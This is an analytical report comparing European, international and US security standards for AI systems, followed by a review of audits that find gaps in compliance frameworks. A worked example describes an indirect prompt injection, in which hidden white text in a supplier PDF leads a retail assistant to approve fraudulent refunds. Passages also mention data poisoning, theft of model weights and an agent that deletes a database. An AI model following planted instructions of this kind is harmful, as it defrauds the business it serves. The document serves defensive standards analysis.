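CEN and CENELEC keep that connection in their draft, prEN 18282, which they released for comment in May 2026. They group the measures under data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each heading has five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Here "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk, although in security the word often means any safeguard.

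The attacks and the five verbs come almost word for word from Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which the draft is meant to support. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, which may explain why the draft has about 11 pages on the five headings from the Act but only about one on threats to generative AI, including language models. That page also doesn't divide measures into the five kinds.

Besides listing threats, the draft requires an organisation to identify the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the relevant threats and the resulting risks before choosing measures. The organisation must then test the measures and document the whole process. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

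Lifecycle stages appear again in the draft's rules on testing, which include a clause on the events in a system's life that trigger tests. The rules also cover assumptions about how much an attacker knows, similar to the grades in ETSI's problem statement, and acceptance criteria, which determine what result counts as a pass. EN 304 223 requires developers to test what they release but doesn't set a result that a system must achieve.

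ISO and IEC also started from threats. In October 2026, after four years of work, they published ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page about the standard by the security consultancy IsecT. Each entry describes the threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and reduce it. The threats include prompt injection and output injection. In output injection, the harm happens in whatever receives the model's output.

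An annex maps the attacks to lifecycle stages and assets, and another part covers how the measures interact. Defences can interfere with each other. For example, limiting logging to protect privacy leaves less evidence of an attack.

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. Any document that starts from attackers can easily have this gap. Suppose an employee at the retailer uploads last year's returns policy by mistake, and the assistant starts refunding goods that are no longer eligible. A list of attacks has no obvious entry for this. EN 304 223's requirements to keep an inventory and track versions apply whatever the cause, and would help the retailer find the outdated file.

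### NIST's outcomes and catalogue

NIST starts from neither attacks nor stages. It is adding AI to two general documents that many organisations already use.

One of them is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The profile keeps the framework's structure and adds considerations and proposed priorities for AI to each subcategory, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains. NIST's three focus areas for the profile are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Only the first overlaps much with EN 304 223.

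The profile contains no requirements. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) gives an example from the "govern" function: making sure that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI and can respond when it makes errors. For the retailer, this would mean knowing that refunds depend on the assistant and deciding who can switch it off. Even so, Mondaq expects that regulators and courts may come to use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security.

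Early reactions from security professionals were mixed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a complaint that the draft had no guidance for arrangements in which one AI directs another.

NIST's other starting point is SP 800-53, its catalogue of security measures, which US federal agencies have to use. A control overlay is a selection from this catalogue, adapted to a particular technology. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the plan for AI overlays, and Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) reports that they will cover generative AI, predictive models and agents. The overlays are also linked to a threat list, since the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), gives the March 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy as its one directly related publication.

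Neither project is finished. The comment period on the profile closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In August, the page for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* gives the current status as "Reviewing Comments". The change from "AI" to "SI" in the name follows an instruction to US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

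The overlays are further behind. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, to gather material for a first public draft. Its project page lists no newer draft. The retailer couldn't use the outline anyway, because its assistant runs on generative AI.

### One attack under two forms

Suppose a supplier sends the retailer a product manual as a PDF, and the retailer adds it to the documents that the assistant searches. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the PDF, in white text, to approve any refund for that product without waiting for the return. Accomplices then buy the product through 200 customer accounts and ask for their money back. The assistant can refund up to €50 on a customer's own order, so they could get back up to €10,000 and keep the goods.

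The table compares the main steps with both texts. The right-hand column uses the five kinds of measure from the CEN/CENELEC draft, but the specific measures are illustrations and don't come from the draft.

| Step in the attack | EN 304 223 | The five kinds of measure |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer adds the manual | Check and clean data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1, required) | Prevent: remove hidden text from incoming files |
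| The assistant follows the instruction | Design the system to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2, required) | Prevent: test the assistant with planted instructions |
| The assistant pays refunds | Grant only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6, required) | Control: cap the total refunded per product and day |
| Refunds for one product rise sharply | Log actions (5.4.2-1, required) and analyse the logs (5.4.2-2, recommended) | Detect: raise an alarm when many refunds follow the same document |
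| Staff find out and react | Prepare incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5, required) | Respond: switch off refunds. Resolve: delete the file and recover the money |

Setting requirements by stage shows who has to do what. From EN 304 223, the retailer can see that its data custodian shares responsibility for checking the manual, that the retailer itself has to limit permissions, and that analysing the logs is optional. It can write its own duties into job descriptions and the model company's into contract terms. It can do much of this before it knows which attack will come.

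This form makes it hard to see whether the provisions add up to a defence. Each looks reasonable by itself, but the reader has to put them together to notice the gaps, and there are several for this attack. The check on data and inputs applies "when designing the model" and again at some revisions. A manual can arrive between those occasions, so a retailer that checked its documents only before launch could argue that it had complied. The attacks that ETSI names for the threat analysis don't include prompt injection. The recommended check for "unintended influence" over the system concerns influence by operators or end-users, not by the supplier or someone who tampered with the supplier's file.

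The duties to analyse threats and to withstand attacks are broad enough to include all of this, so a careful security team would cover it anyway. But a careless team could miss it and still produce a record for every provision.

With the attack-based form, the team starts by looking up the attack, which the CEN/CENELEC draft covers in two places. The manual counts as data poisoning under the draft's broad definition, and also as indirect prompt injection. Under data poisoning, the team would find all five kinds of measure to work through, but the generative AI clause, where it would look for prompt injection, is much shorter. The amount of help therefore depends on what the team calls the attack. ISO/IEC 27090 is simpler to use here because it lists prompt injection as a threat.

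The right heading makes gaps easy to see. If the team has written nothing next to "detect", it knows that it would not notice the attack. A limit of €50 per refund may satisfy the rule on permissions, since the assistant needs to refund that much to do its job, but a team that asks, under "control", how to contain the total loss from a successful attack will soon think of a daily limit.

The attack-based form is less clear about who should act. The CEN and CENELEC draft takes its roles from the AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. The retailer would be both, but neither role corresponds to its data custodian, who is best placed to check the manual. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity. If the attacker had used an employee's stolen password to add the file, the measures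 against poisoning would still apply to the file, but protecting the account would fall under another standard. EN 304 223 at least requires a review of access to data and models.

Sorting the same measures by NIST's six functions would similarly reveal a missing alarm, under "detect". It would not lead the retailer to look for white text in a PDF unless someone had already thought of that attack.

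### The case for each form

The best argument for organising by stage is that most measures work against more than one attack. Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the damage from prompt injection, from a tampered model and from an ordinary software error. Someone organising a list by attack has to repeat such a measure under every heading or risk leaving it out. Setting requirements for each stage also suits companies because they have separate budgets, teams and suppliers for building a system and running it.

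The requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" will still apply to attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas ETSI's list of four types had no heading for prompt injection years after the attack became known. But the requirement lasts longer because it is vague. An assessor can't test a system against all adversarial attacks, and will have to choose some from a threat list.

Organising a standard by attack has the advantage here. It gives testers specific attacks to try and lets reviewers compare the standard with what attackers actually do. If a new attack has no entry, reviewers can easily see the omission, while in a stage-based standard a general provision can seem to cover it. But a standard organised by attack needs constant revision. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years to write, and attacks on AI change much faster than that.

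NIST's approach lets a company that already runs its security by the Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53 extend its existing program to AI, without a second set of audits and vocabulary. It also avoids treating AI as separate from the servers and accounts it depends on. But AI-specific advice is hard to find when it is scattered across a general framework, and for now the retailer would be working from a preliminary draft.

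Threat lists and stage-based standards overlap a good deal. ETSI sorted problems by stage in its threat list and cites threat lists in its stage-based standard, and both of the 2026 documents that start from attacks relate them to the lifecycle. The choice of form mainly affects what a reader finds first and what takes extra work. For the retailer, EN 304 223 is better for assigning tasks and a threat list is better for checking whether those tasks are enough, and I would not expect either to work well for both purposes.

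Some practitioners have tried to combine the forms. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser argues that each existing framework covers one part of the work. He and Sounil Yu drew up a grid that sets NIST's six functions against eight types of AI asset, such as models, training data and the data a system uses while running. Security teams fill in the processes and technologies they have and look for empty cells. A retailer that logged which documents its assistant read, but never analysed the logs, would have little to enter under "detect" for the data its assistant uses while running.

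## What a close reading shows to be missing

Reading EN 304 223 provision by provision reveals gaps in the standard, much as Zeltser and Yu's grid reveals gaps in a company's defences. Some duties are missing, and others are worded so loosely that a company could meet them with very little work. Other documents fill some of these gaps, mostly with advice and often for only a few kinds of company.

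### No pass mark

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring that a system be secure. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but does not define "withstand".

The standard doesn't specify how well a system must "withstand" attacks. Taken literally, the provision would require a system that no crafted input can fool, which nobody knows how to build. ETSI must have meant resistance to some degree, because it accepts in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain.

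The degree matters a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's assistant ignores 99 per cent of hidden instructions to pay a refund. If the accomplices in the earlier example make one attempt from each of their 200 customer accounts, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With refunds capped at €50, the retailer would lose about €100 on average, which it could tolerate. The same success rate would be disastrous for an assistant that can change suppliers' bank details. An assessor relying only on provision 5.1.2-2 can't distinguish the two cases.

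The provisions on testing also leave gaps. Developers have to test what they release "as part of a security assessment process" (5.2.5-1), so an assessor can check that a test took place. Operators have to test before deployment (5.2.5-2), but the provision doesn't specify what to test for, and an operator might argue that checking the assistant's answers for accuracy is enough. Both have to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3), but the provision doesn't specify which ones. No provision bars the release of a system that fails. A developer who can't remove a threat has to tell operators about it (5.1.3-2) and may then release the system.

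ETSI's guide, TR 104 128, is more specific about which attacks to try. It suggests testing chatbots against the common attack patterns on OWASP's list for language models. It also suggests using red teams (testers who play the attacker) on new language models to help ensure "acceptable quality and security", but doesn't define what is acceptable. TS 104 216, the separate specification on assessment, was still in development when Wired-Gov reported on the new standard.

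The draft European standard prEN 18282 goes further. In its scope, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial attacks and loss of confidentiality. But the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which is too short to set a threshold for every attack and type of system, so it probably describes how providers should choose their own. The draft is also for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Other companies can use it, but a shop's support assistant would probably not have to meet it even once it is final.

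### Model weights and the strength of the attacker

Only one provision mentions model weights. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place if the weights or training data could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2), but ETSI doesn't say what the protections should be proportionate to. Encryption and a short list of authorised staff may be enough for a model that recommends shoes. But a foreign intelligence service might try to steal the weights of a leading general-purpose model, and the developer couldn't undo the theft with a security update.

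For this provision, ETSI's guide refers readers to its advice on sensitive data, which is to encrypt it, require multi-factor authentication, limit access by role and set up alerts for unusual access. The guide gives the same advice on access to a company selling a large multimodal model as to a mid-size firm with a fraud detector. Elsewhere, it suggests that the first company keep its model's weights in a separate, isolated enclave.

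RAND, an American research organisation, takes a more systematic approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, sorted attackers by resources and skill, and estimated how feasible each attack would be for each group. From this they defined five security levels and proposed a benchmark set of measures for each.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
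|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state cyber organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those organisations |

A developer at SL1 and another at SL5 could both claim to have "proportionate protections". *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the range in practice. The speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to move weights into data centres. It is unclear from 5.2.1-4.2 whether laptops are good enough.

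RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to the techniques and design knowledge behind advanced models. It identifies 44 ways to obtain them and again proposes five levels. EN 304 223 has no provision on this kind of asset. Its inventory and access rules would help protect source code and documents, but a researcher can give away some insights in a short conversation.

RAND's levels are not requirements. RAND calls the newer framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a company can use it to work out what protection it needs but can't conform to it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to turn the top level into a written standard for AI data centres, but it is a first revision, and very few companies need protection that strong.

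The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to filling the gap for the most capable models. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining which attackers their security is meant to stop. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter doesn't cover the many developers of less capable models, such as a bank whose fraud-detection model would be valuable to fraudsters.

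ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the hardware and software on which models run. Many of its requirements are concrete. Designers must disable debugging ports after manufacture, prohibit remote access with full administrator rights, and prevent customers who share a chip from reaching each other's data. The platform must also keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, which directly protects model weights.

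But TS 104 033 is for designers of computing platforms, and it doesn't grade attackers either. Its general baseline comes from ETSI's standard for consumer devices, such as smart home products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes that standard as protection against elementary attacks, such as guessing a weak password. The requirements specific to AI platforms go well beyond this, but a data centre that holds a leading model still needs a separate analysis of who might attack it.

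An annex to TS 104 033 lists which platform requirements support which provisions of EN 304 223, but it omits the provision on weights. ETSI lists four clauses as supporting the duty to withstand attacks. Three contain only recommendations, covering intrusion response, resilience and the detection of attacks on a model in use. The fourth requires platforms to resume training after an error or attack, which is useful to a company training a model but wouldn't help the retailer stop a hidden instruction.

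### Noticing an attack is optional

Operators must keep logs (5.4.2-1) but are only advised to analyse them (5.4.2-2). The other provisions that would help an organisation notice an attack are also recommendations: monitoring performance (5.4.2-4), monitoring the model's internal states (5.4.2-3), reviewing the infrastructure (5.1.3-4) and encouraging staff to report risks (5.1.2-5.1). Organisations must create and test an incident plan (5.2.2-5), but no specific requirement obliges them to have a way of detecting incidents.

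Independent testing is also a recommendation (5.2.5-2.1), so a developer's own staff can design the security test, run it and decide whether the result is good enough.

ETSI's guide gives a stricter reading of these recommendations, stating that organisations follow them unless they are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. On that reading, a retailer that never looked at its logs would need a reason. But the guide isn't binding, and EN 304 223 contains no general duty for organisations to record why they skipped a recommendation.

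The guide's examples also assume that a company monitors its systems. In one, a team investigates a 20 per cent jump in fraud signals, finds odd entries in recent training data and goes back to an earlier model. A company that stored its logs without monitoring them would not have seen the jump.

TS 104 033 does more to protect logs than to get them analysed. ETSI requires platforms to restrict access to logs and recommends making tampering detectable. It again only recommends detecting anomalies. The annex links the platform requirements to the duty to keep logs but not to the provision on analysing them.

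Leaving independent testing optional is easier to justify than leaving log analysis optional. Outside testers who know AI can be too expensive for a small charity, but log analysis can be as simple as a shop employee reading through last week's refunds.

### Whose risk tolerance counts

Once operators have identified the risks, they apply measures based on several considerations, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). ETSI names few specific defences against AI attacks, so operators largely choose their defences under this provision. They must still meet the other requirements, so they can't stop logging because storage is expensive.

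Weighing cost is sensible when the operator bears the loss. If a filter for hidden instructions costs €30,000 a year and would prevent €5,000 in fraudulent refunds, the retailer is right not to buy it. But most of the loss can fall on other people, as in the guide's scenario of a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments. If an attacker gets the chatbot to reveal what patients have typed, the patients suffer most, while the hospital's loss depends on fines and damage to its reputation. The provision refers to the hospital's risk tolerance and doesn't mention the patients'.

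ETSI's guide recommends scoring threats by impact and likelihood, and counting regulatory risks such as data protection, but most of the reasons it gives for its priorities are costs to the organisation. It treats attacks on a fraud detector as a high priority because fraudulent transactions are expensive, and copyright violations as a high risk for a model provider because they can lead to legal liability.

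The standard is also uneven about what an organisation has to document and disclose. Operators must justify the choice of a poorly documented model in writing (5.2.3-2), but not a decision that a known threat is too expensive to address. If the developer reported the threat, the operator must pass the warning on. An operator that found the threat itself has to disclose it only if it counts as a limitation or failure mode that users must be told about.

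The CEN/CENELEC draft makes it harder to leave other people's losses out of the calculation for high-risk systems. It takes its general definition of risk, the probability and severity of harm, from the AI Act, and its introduction names harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. It also requires providers to justify alternative measures in writing.

### Systems that act for themselves

ETSI EN 304 223 never uses the term "AI agent", which means a system that decides on and carries out actions, usually through other software. The main provision that applies to agents is the limit on permissions (5.1.2-6). Human oversight is a recommendation (5.1.4-1), unless the organisation relies on it to reduce a risk (5.1.4-3).

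Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but usually not how often, in what order, or on whose instructions. An agent allowed to send email for its job can send one message or ten thousand. Agents that work for hours raise further problems, such as how to stop one mid-task, what it may keep in memory, and how it should check the identity of another company's agent. EN 304 223 has no specific provision on any of these.

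ETSI's guide covers more, mainly in its advice on permissions and oversight. It recommends assessing all the states a model could get into, including those the designers didn't expect, and testing how added tools work in combination. It also describes two forms of human oversight for a chatbot that can act. If the chatbot books appointments or orders office supplies, staff can cancel the action afterwards, because the impact is low to moderate. If it offers customers personalised packages, which carries high legal and reputational risks, an employee must approve each one first. The standard itself doesn't match oversight to the stakes in this way.

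CEN/CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties". If an agent deletes a customer database because it misinterpreted its task, no third party was involved, so the measures in their draft may not apply. EN 304 223 is broader because the duty in 5.1.2-2 includes unexpected inputs and system failure.

Other organisations have written more about agents. ETSI's guide refers readers to OWASP's entry on "excessive agency", and in December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of the top ten risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. In January 2026 Singapore's government published a governance framework that advises companies to limit what agents can do and to decide which actions need a person's approval. NIST has not yet released its planned overlays for agents. Security teams therefore have plenty of advice, but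 a customer will learn little about whether a supplier followed any of it from a claim of conformity with EN 304 223.

### No duty to report, and no measure of results

EN 304 223 contains no duty to report an incident to an authority or to other companies, and it doesn't clearly require operators to tell their own users. It recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators support end-users and affected entities during and after an incident (5.3.1-3). It requires operators to tell end-users about "security relevant updates" (5.3.1-2.2), which ETSI's guide interprets as changes to the software. In one of the guide's examples, the operator tells staff that it has switched off a chatbot's email function after a prompt injection attack. An operator that changed nothing after an attack might not have to tell users about it.

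Nearly all the required information also flows one way, from developers to operators to end-users. If the retailer discovers a hidden instruction that reliably fools its assistant, other customers of the same model company are probably vulnerable too. The model company has to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports (5.2.2-4), but the retailer has no duty to report what it found.

The law fills part of this gap. EU data protection law can require a company to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, the AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and signatories of the EU code commit to reporting serious incidents with the most capable models. But a fraud that costs a shop €10,000 and exposes no personal data could easily fall outside all three. ETSI can't make a regulator collect reports of such incidents, but it could have required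 companies to tell their suppliers about them.

The standard also has no measure of results, so organisations don't have to record how many attacks succeeded, how long each went unnoticed or what share of test attacks the system resisted. They must repeat the threat analysis after a change of settings (5.1.3-1.1), but not after an incident. The standard recommends regular reviews of the analysis but doesn't require them (5.1.3-1).

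The companion documents add little on measurement. ETSI's guide gives advice on testing human reviewers and lists an ETSI report on measurement and auditing for conventional cybersecurity. TS 104 033 mentions the recovery point objective, the amount of recent work an organisation can tolerate losing in a failure, but sets no value for it. As a result, a company could follow EN 304 223 for five years and have no figures to show whether its systems had become safer, and researchers evaluating the standard would have the same problem.

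### How far the drafters' reply goes

The best defence of these omissions is that a baseline has to suit everyone. ETSI intended its guide for large enterprises, government departments, charities, local authorities and independent developers, among others. When it published the earlier version of the standard, ETSI (2025) described the provisions as high-level and said the aim was to raise the security of all AI systems. The AI Standards Hub, which held a consultation session on EN 304 223, similarly hopes that training and conformity assessment will spread the standard "without unnecessary burden".

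On this view, detail belongs in companion documents. SecurityBrief UK reported that ETSI had promised a guide with case studies for small and medium-sized firms, and that guide became TR 104 128. It adapts its advice to the size of the organisation. For a small team building an open language model, it replaces a formal risk framework with a wiki page on how the team assesses risks, and describes testing the accuracy of human reviewers as "a nice to have". ETSI can also revise a guide more easily than a European Standard, which matters when attacks change quickly.

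This is a good reply to the complaint that the standard lacks technical detail, because a fixed pass mark would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A shoe shop, for example, should not have to reach SL5. The same argument is a fair reason to leave independent testing as a recommendation.

It works less well for the other omissions, because a rule can apply to every organisation and still require more of those with more at stake. ETSI already writes some requirements this way. For example, only developers who offer an API to outsiders must protect it. The table illustrates similar rules for the omissions above.

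| Omission | A rule that could fit any organisation |
|---|---|
| No pass mark | Choose a pass mark before testing, and record what you did about any failure |
| No grading of attackers | State which attackers your protections are meant to stop |
| Log analysis is optional | Review the logs as often as the possible damage warrants |
| Operators weigh cost against their own risk tolerance | Record each known risk you leave untreated and who would bear the loss |
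| Little on agents | Require approval or a hard limit for actions that nobody can reverse |
| No duty to report | Tell affected users and the relevant supplier about a successful attack |
| No measure of results | Record known incidents and how long each went unnoticed |

Several of these rules would produce more paperwork, though a small company could meet most of the rules in a few pages. A company could also choose an easy pass mark or claim that it only needs to stop amateurs, but it would have to say so in writing, and a customer could then object.

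The consumer-device standard also shows that a baseline can be precise. For example, it prohibits universal default passwords, which a tester can check for. ETSI published a test method for the standard, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security values the method because it makes test results comparable. AI is harder to test, since nobody has a check for prompt injection as simple as trying a default password. This difficulty is a better excuse for the vagueness of "withstand" than for leaving log analysis optional.

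Companion guides can't make up for a missing requirement. TR 104 128 is advisory and states that other solutions can also meet the provisions. A company can therefore ignore the guide and still conform, although a careful company will read its 60-odd pages and probably end up with a much safer system than the standard requires.

That matters because the AI Standards Hub recommends the standard as a common baseline for supplier requirements and procurement. A supplier can currently conform to it and still keep valuable weights behind weak protections, never read its logs and tell nobody when an attack succeeds. Until ETSI tightens the text, buyers who care about these points will have to write them into their own contracts.

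## Line-by-line audits and expert surveys of the gaps

One reader's list of gaps depends on what that reader happens to notice. To make such lists more reliable, some researchers have had several people search the same standard independently and compare their findings. Others have compared standards with a list of known problems or asked experts to rank what AI security lacks. None of the studies described here examined EN 304 223, but many of the faults they found also appear in it.

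### How a line-by-line audit works

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, audited three US documents on conventional cybersecurity: the tax authority's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075), the payment-card industry's standard (PCI DSS) and a standard for the North American electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6). They looked for the security problems that would remain if an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more.

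Six researchers, with about 14 years' experience on average, started with the tax rules. Each read every line alone and, for each problem, logged the exact phrase, what was wrong with it and any publicly known cases. They then reviewed each other's findings and kept only those that all six accepted. This removed 15 issues, 11 because a later section of the document supplied the missing detail and four because the researchers disagreed. *How to Hack Compliance* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on the method, explains that the researchers had no time to settle disagreements, so the final list may omit some real faults.

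The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers' alpha for the tax rules was 0.815, so they disagreed less than a fifth as much as chance would predict. They then split into smaller groups for the other two documents, and alpha was about 0.80 for each. These scores are good, but they only show that people with similar backgrounds and the same instructions flag the same lines, and the whole group could still miss a fault or be too strict.

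They sorted the issues by root cause:

- **Data vulnerability:** following the text would expose data.
- **Unenforceable measure:** nobody could enforce the text as written.
- **Under-defined process:** the text leaves out steps that a secure process needs.
- **Ambiguous specification:** readers could interpret the text differently, and some readings are unsafe.

They also rated each issue's probability and severity, and used a US Army risk matrix to combine the two into a risk level. Four compliance experts then checked 49 of the 148 issues, a sample that over-represented the most serious ones. An expert could confirm an issue from experience, say it could plausibly occur elsewhere, or reject it.

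| Document | Measures | Issues found | Issues per 100 measures | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data rules | 309 | 81 | 26 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment-card standard | 851 | 46 | 5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid standard | 79 | 21 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 issues, but only one of these was in the grid standard. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, argued that others in the series, which the researchers had not considered, cover some of the gaps. The objection is fair, even though the expert had an obvious motive to defend the standards. Someone who audited EN 304 223 alone could also list gaps in conventional cybersecurity that a company already fills by following another standard.

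The totals are also a poor guide to which document is best. Stevens and colleagues considered the grid standard the strongest of the three, "qualitatively and quantitatively", and it has the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest. Per measure, it has about as many issues as the tax rules and five times as many as the payment-card standard.

Seven of the grid issues involve undefined terms such as "when feasible", and ten of the payment-card issues involve actions with no deadline. None of the 21 grid passages makes clear who has to act. EN 304 223 does assign duties to named roles, but it also has undefined terms and missing deadlines.

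Two passages in the payment-card standard give companies an incentive to do less. Under both, assessors carry out extra checks only if a company has a particular measure, such as automated monitoring, so a company worried about fines could avoid the checks by not having the measure. The human oversight requirement in EN 304 223 has a similar weakness, because a company can avoid it by not relying on human oversight.

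In the tax rules, 40 of the 81 issues are in one section, which the tax authority had copied from an old edition of NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice, but the copy still required staff to change their passwords at regular intervals, which encourages people to write them down. The provisions that EN 304 223 took from the UK Code could become outdated in the same way.

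### The same method applied to AI frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, applied this method to three AI documents between May 2023 and May 2024:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which gives voluntary guidance on AI risks of all kinds
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator
- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which organisations use to assess their own systems

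Five researchers read the NIST framework, the ICO toolkit and ALTAI and found 136 concerns. Agreement among the researchers, measured by alpha, was 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and a finding was kept only if at least three of them agreed with it.

The researchers excluded 12 concerns because of the experts' review. The experts also changed the researchers' minds about the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer on whether data processing is lawful. The researchers had thought the advice too vague to enforce, but came to accept that an organisation could document the consultation and an assessor could check the record.

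| Root cause | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Unenforceable measure | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 30 | 28 |

Under-defined processes account for 60 of the 136 concerns. For example, the NIST framework refers to systems that "exceed risk tolerances" without specifying when a system has done so. One of the data vulnerabilities is that the ICO suggests, but does not require, that organisations map how data flows through their systems.

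These faults would be serious in a security standard, but two of the three documents were not written as one. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI covers trustworthy AI in general. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this and say their target is organisations that treat such documents as security guides. That warning is reasonable, but guidance is meant to recommend measures, so the fact that it doesn't require them is a weak criticism.

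Some of the concerns also have little to do with security. One is that ALTAI has no consistent definition of fairness, which the researchers illustrate with an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued female applicants. That case involved no attacker or stolen data. A company looking for security gaps would have to remove such entries from the list first.

### What the percentages mean

Madhavan and colleagues went further than the 2020 audit by turning their ratings into numbers. Each concern gets a risk score:

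Risk score = probability × severity

Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). For example, EN 304 223 makes log analysis optional. An auditor might judge that attackers are "likely" (4) to benefit and that the damage would be "critical" (3), which gives a risk score of 4 × 3 = 12 out of 20. An auditor who expected only "moderate" damage (2) would score it 8.

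The labels are only rough categories, so multiplying them can give odd results. A catastrophe that seldom happens also scores 2 × 4 = 8, but few companies would equate even a rare complete loss of a system with minor damage that happens several times.

The researchers calculated four metrics from the scores. In the formulas, n is the number of concerns in a document and c is one of the root causes.

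| Metric | Formula | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index (RSI) | Sum of all risk scores ÷ n | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) | Sum of risk scores in c ÷ sum of all risk scores; the figures are averages over the causes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) | Sum over all causes of (concerns in c ÷ n) × RCVS of c | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
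| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ n × 100 | 69.23 | 80.00 | 75.00 |

The headline findings come from the last row. According to the abstract, the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks "unaddressed", and 80.00 per cent of the ICO toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. The ICO figure does not necessarily mean that the toolkit deals with only a fifth of the serious risks to an AI system.

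The formula doesn't support that reading. "Unaddressed" means only that the auditors rated a concern high or extremely high, and the denominator is the number of concerns they found. The 80.00 per cent therefore means that they considered 24 of their 30 concerns about the toolkit serious. The calculation leaves out the risks that the toolkit handles well. Finding another 30 trivial faults would have made the document look worse but lowered the gap to 40 per cent (24 ÷ 60).

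The percentages also don't match the ratings that the researchers report for each document:

| Document | Rated high or extremely high | Share of concerns | Published gap | Concerns implied by the published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 49 of 78 | 63% | 69.23% | 54 |
| ICO toolkit | 19 of 30 | 63% | 80.00% | 24 |
| ALTAI | 17 of 28 | 61% | 75.00% | 21 |

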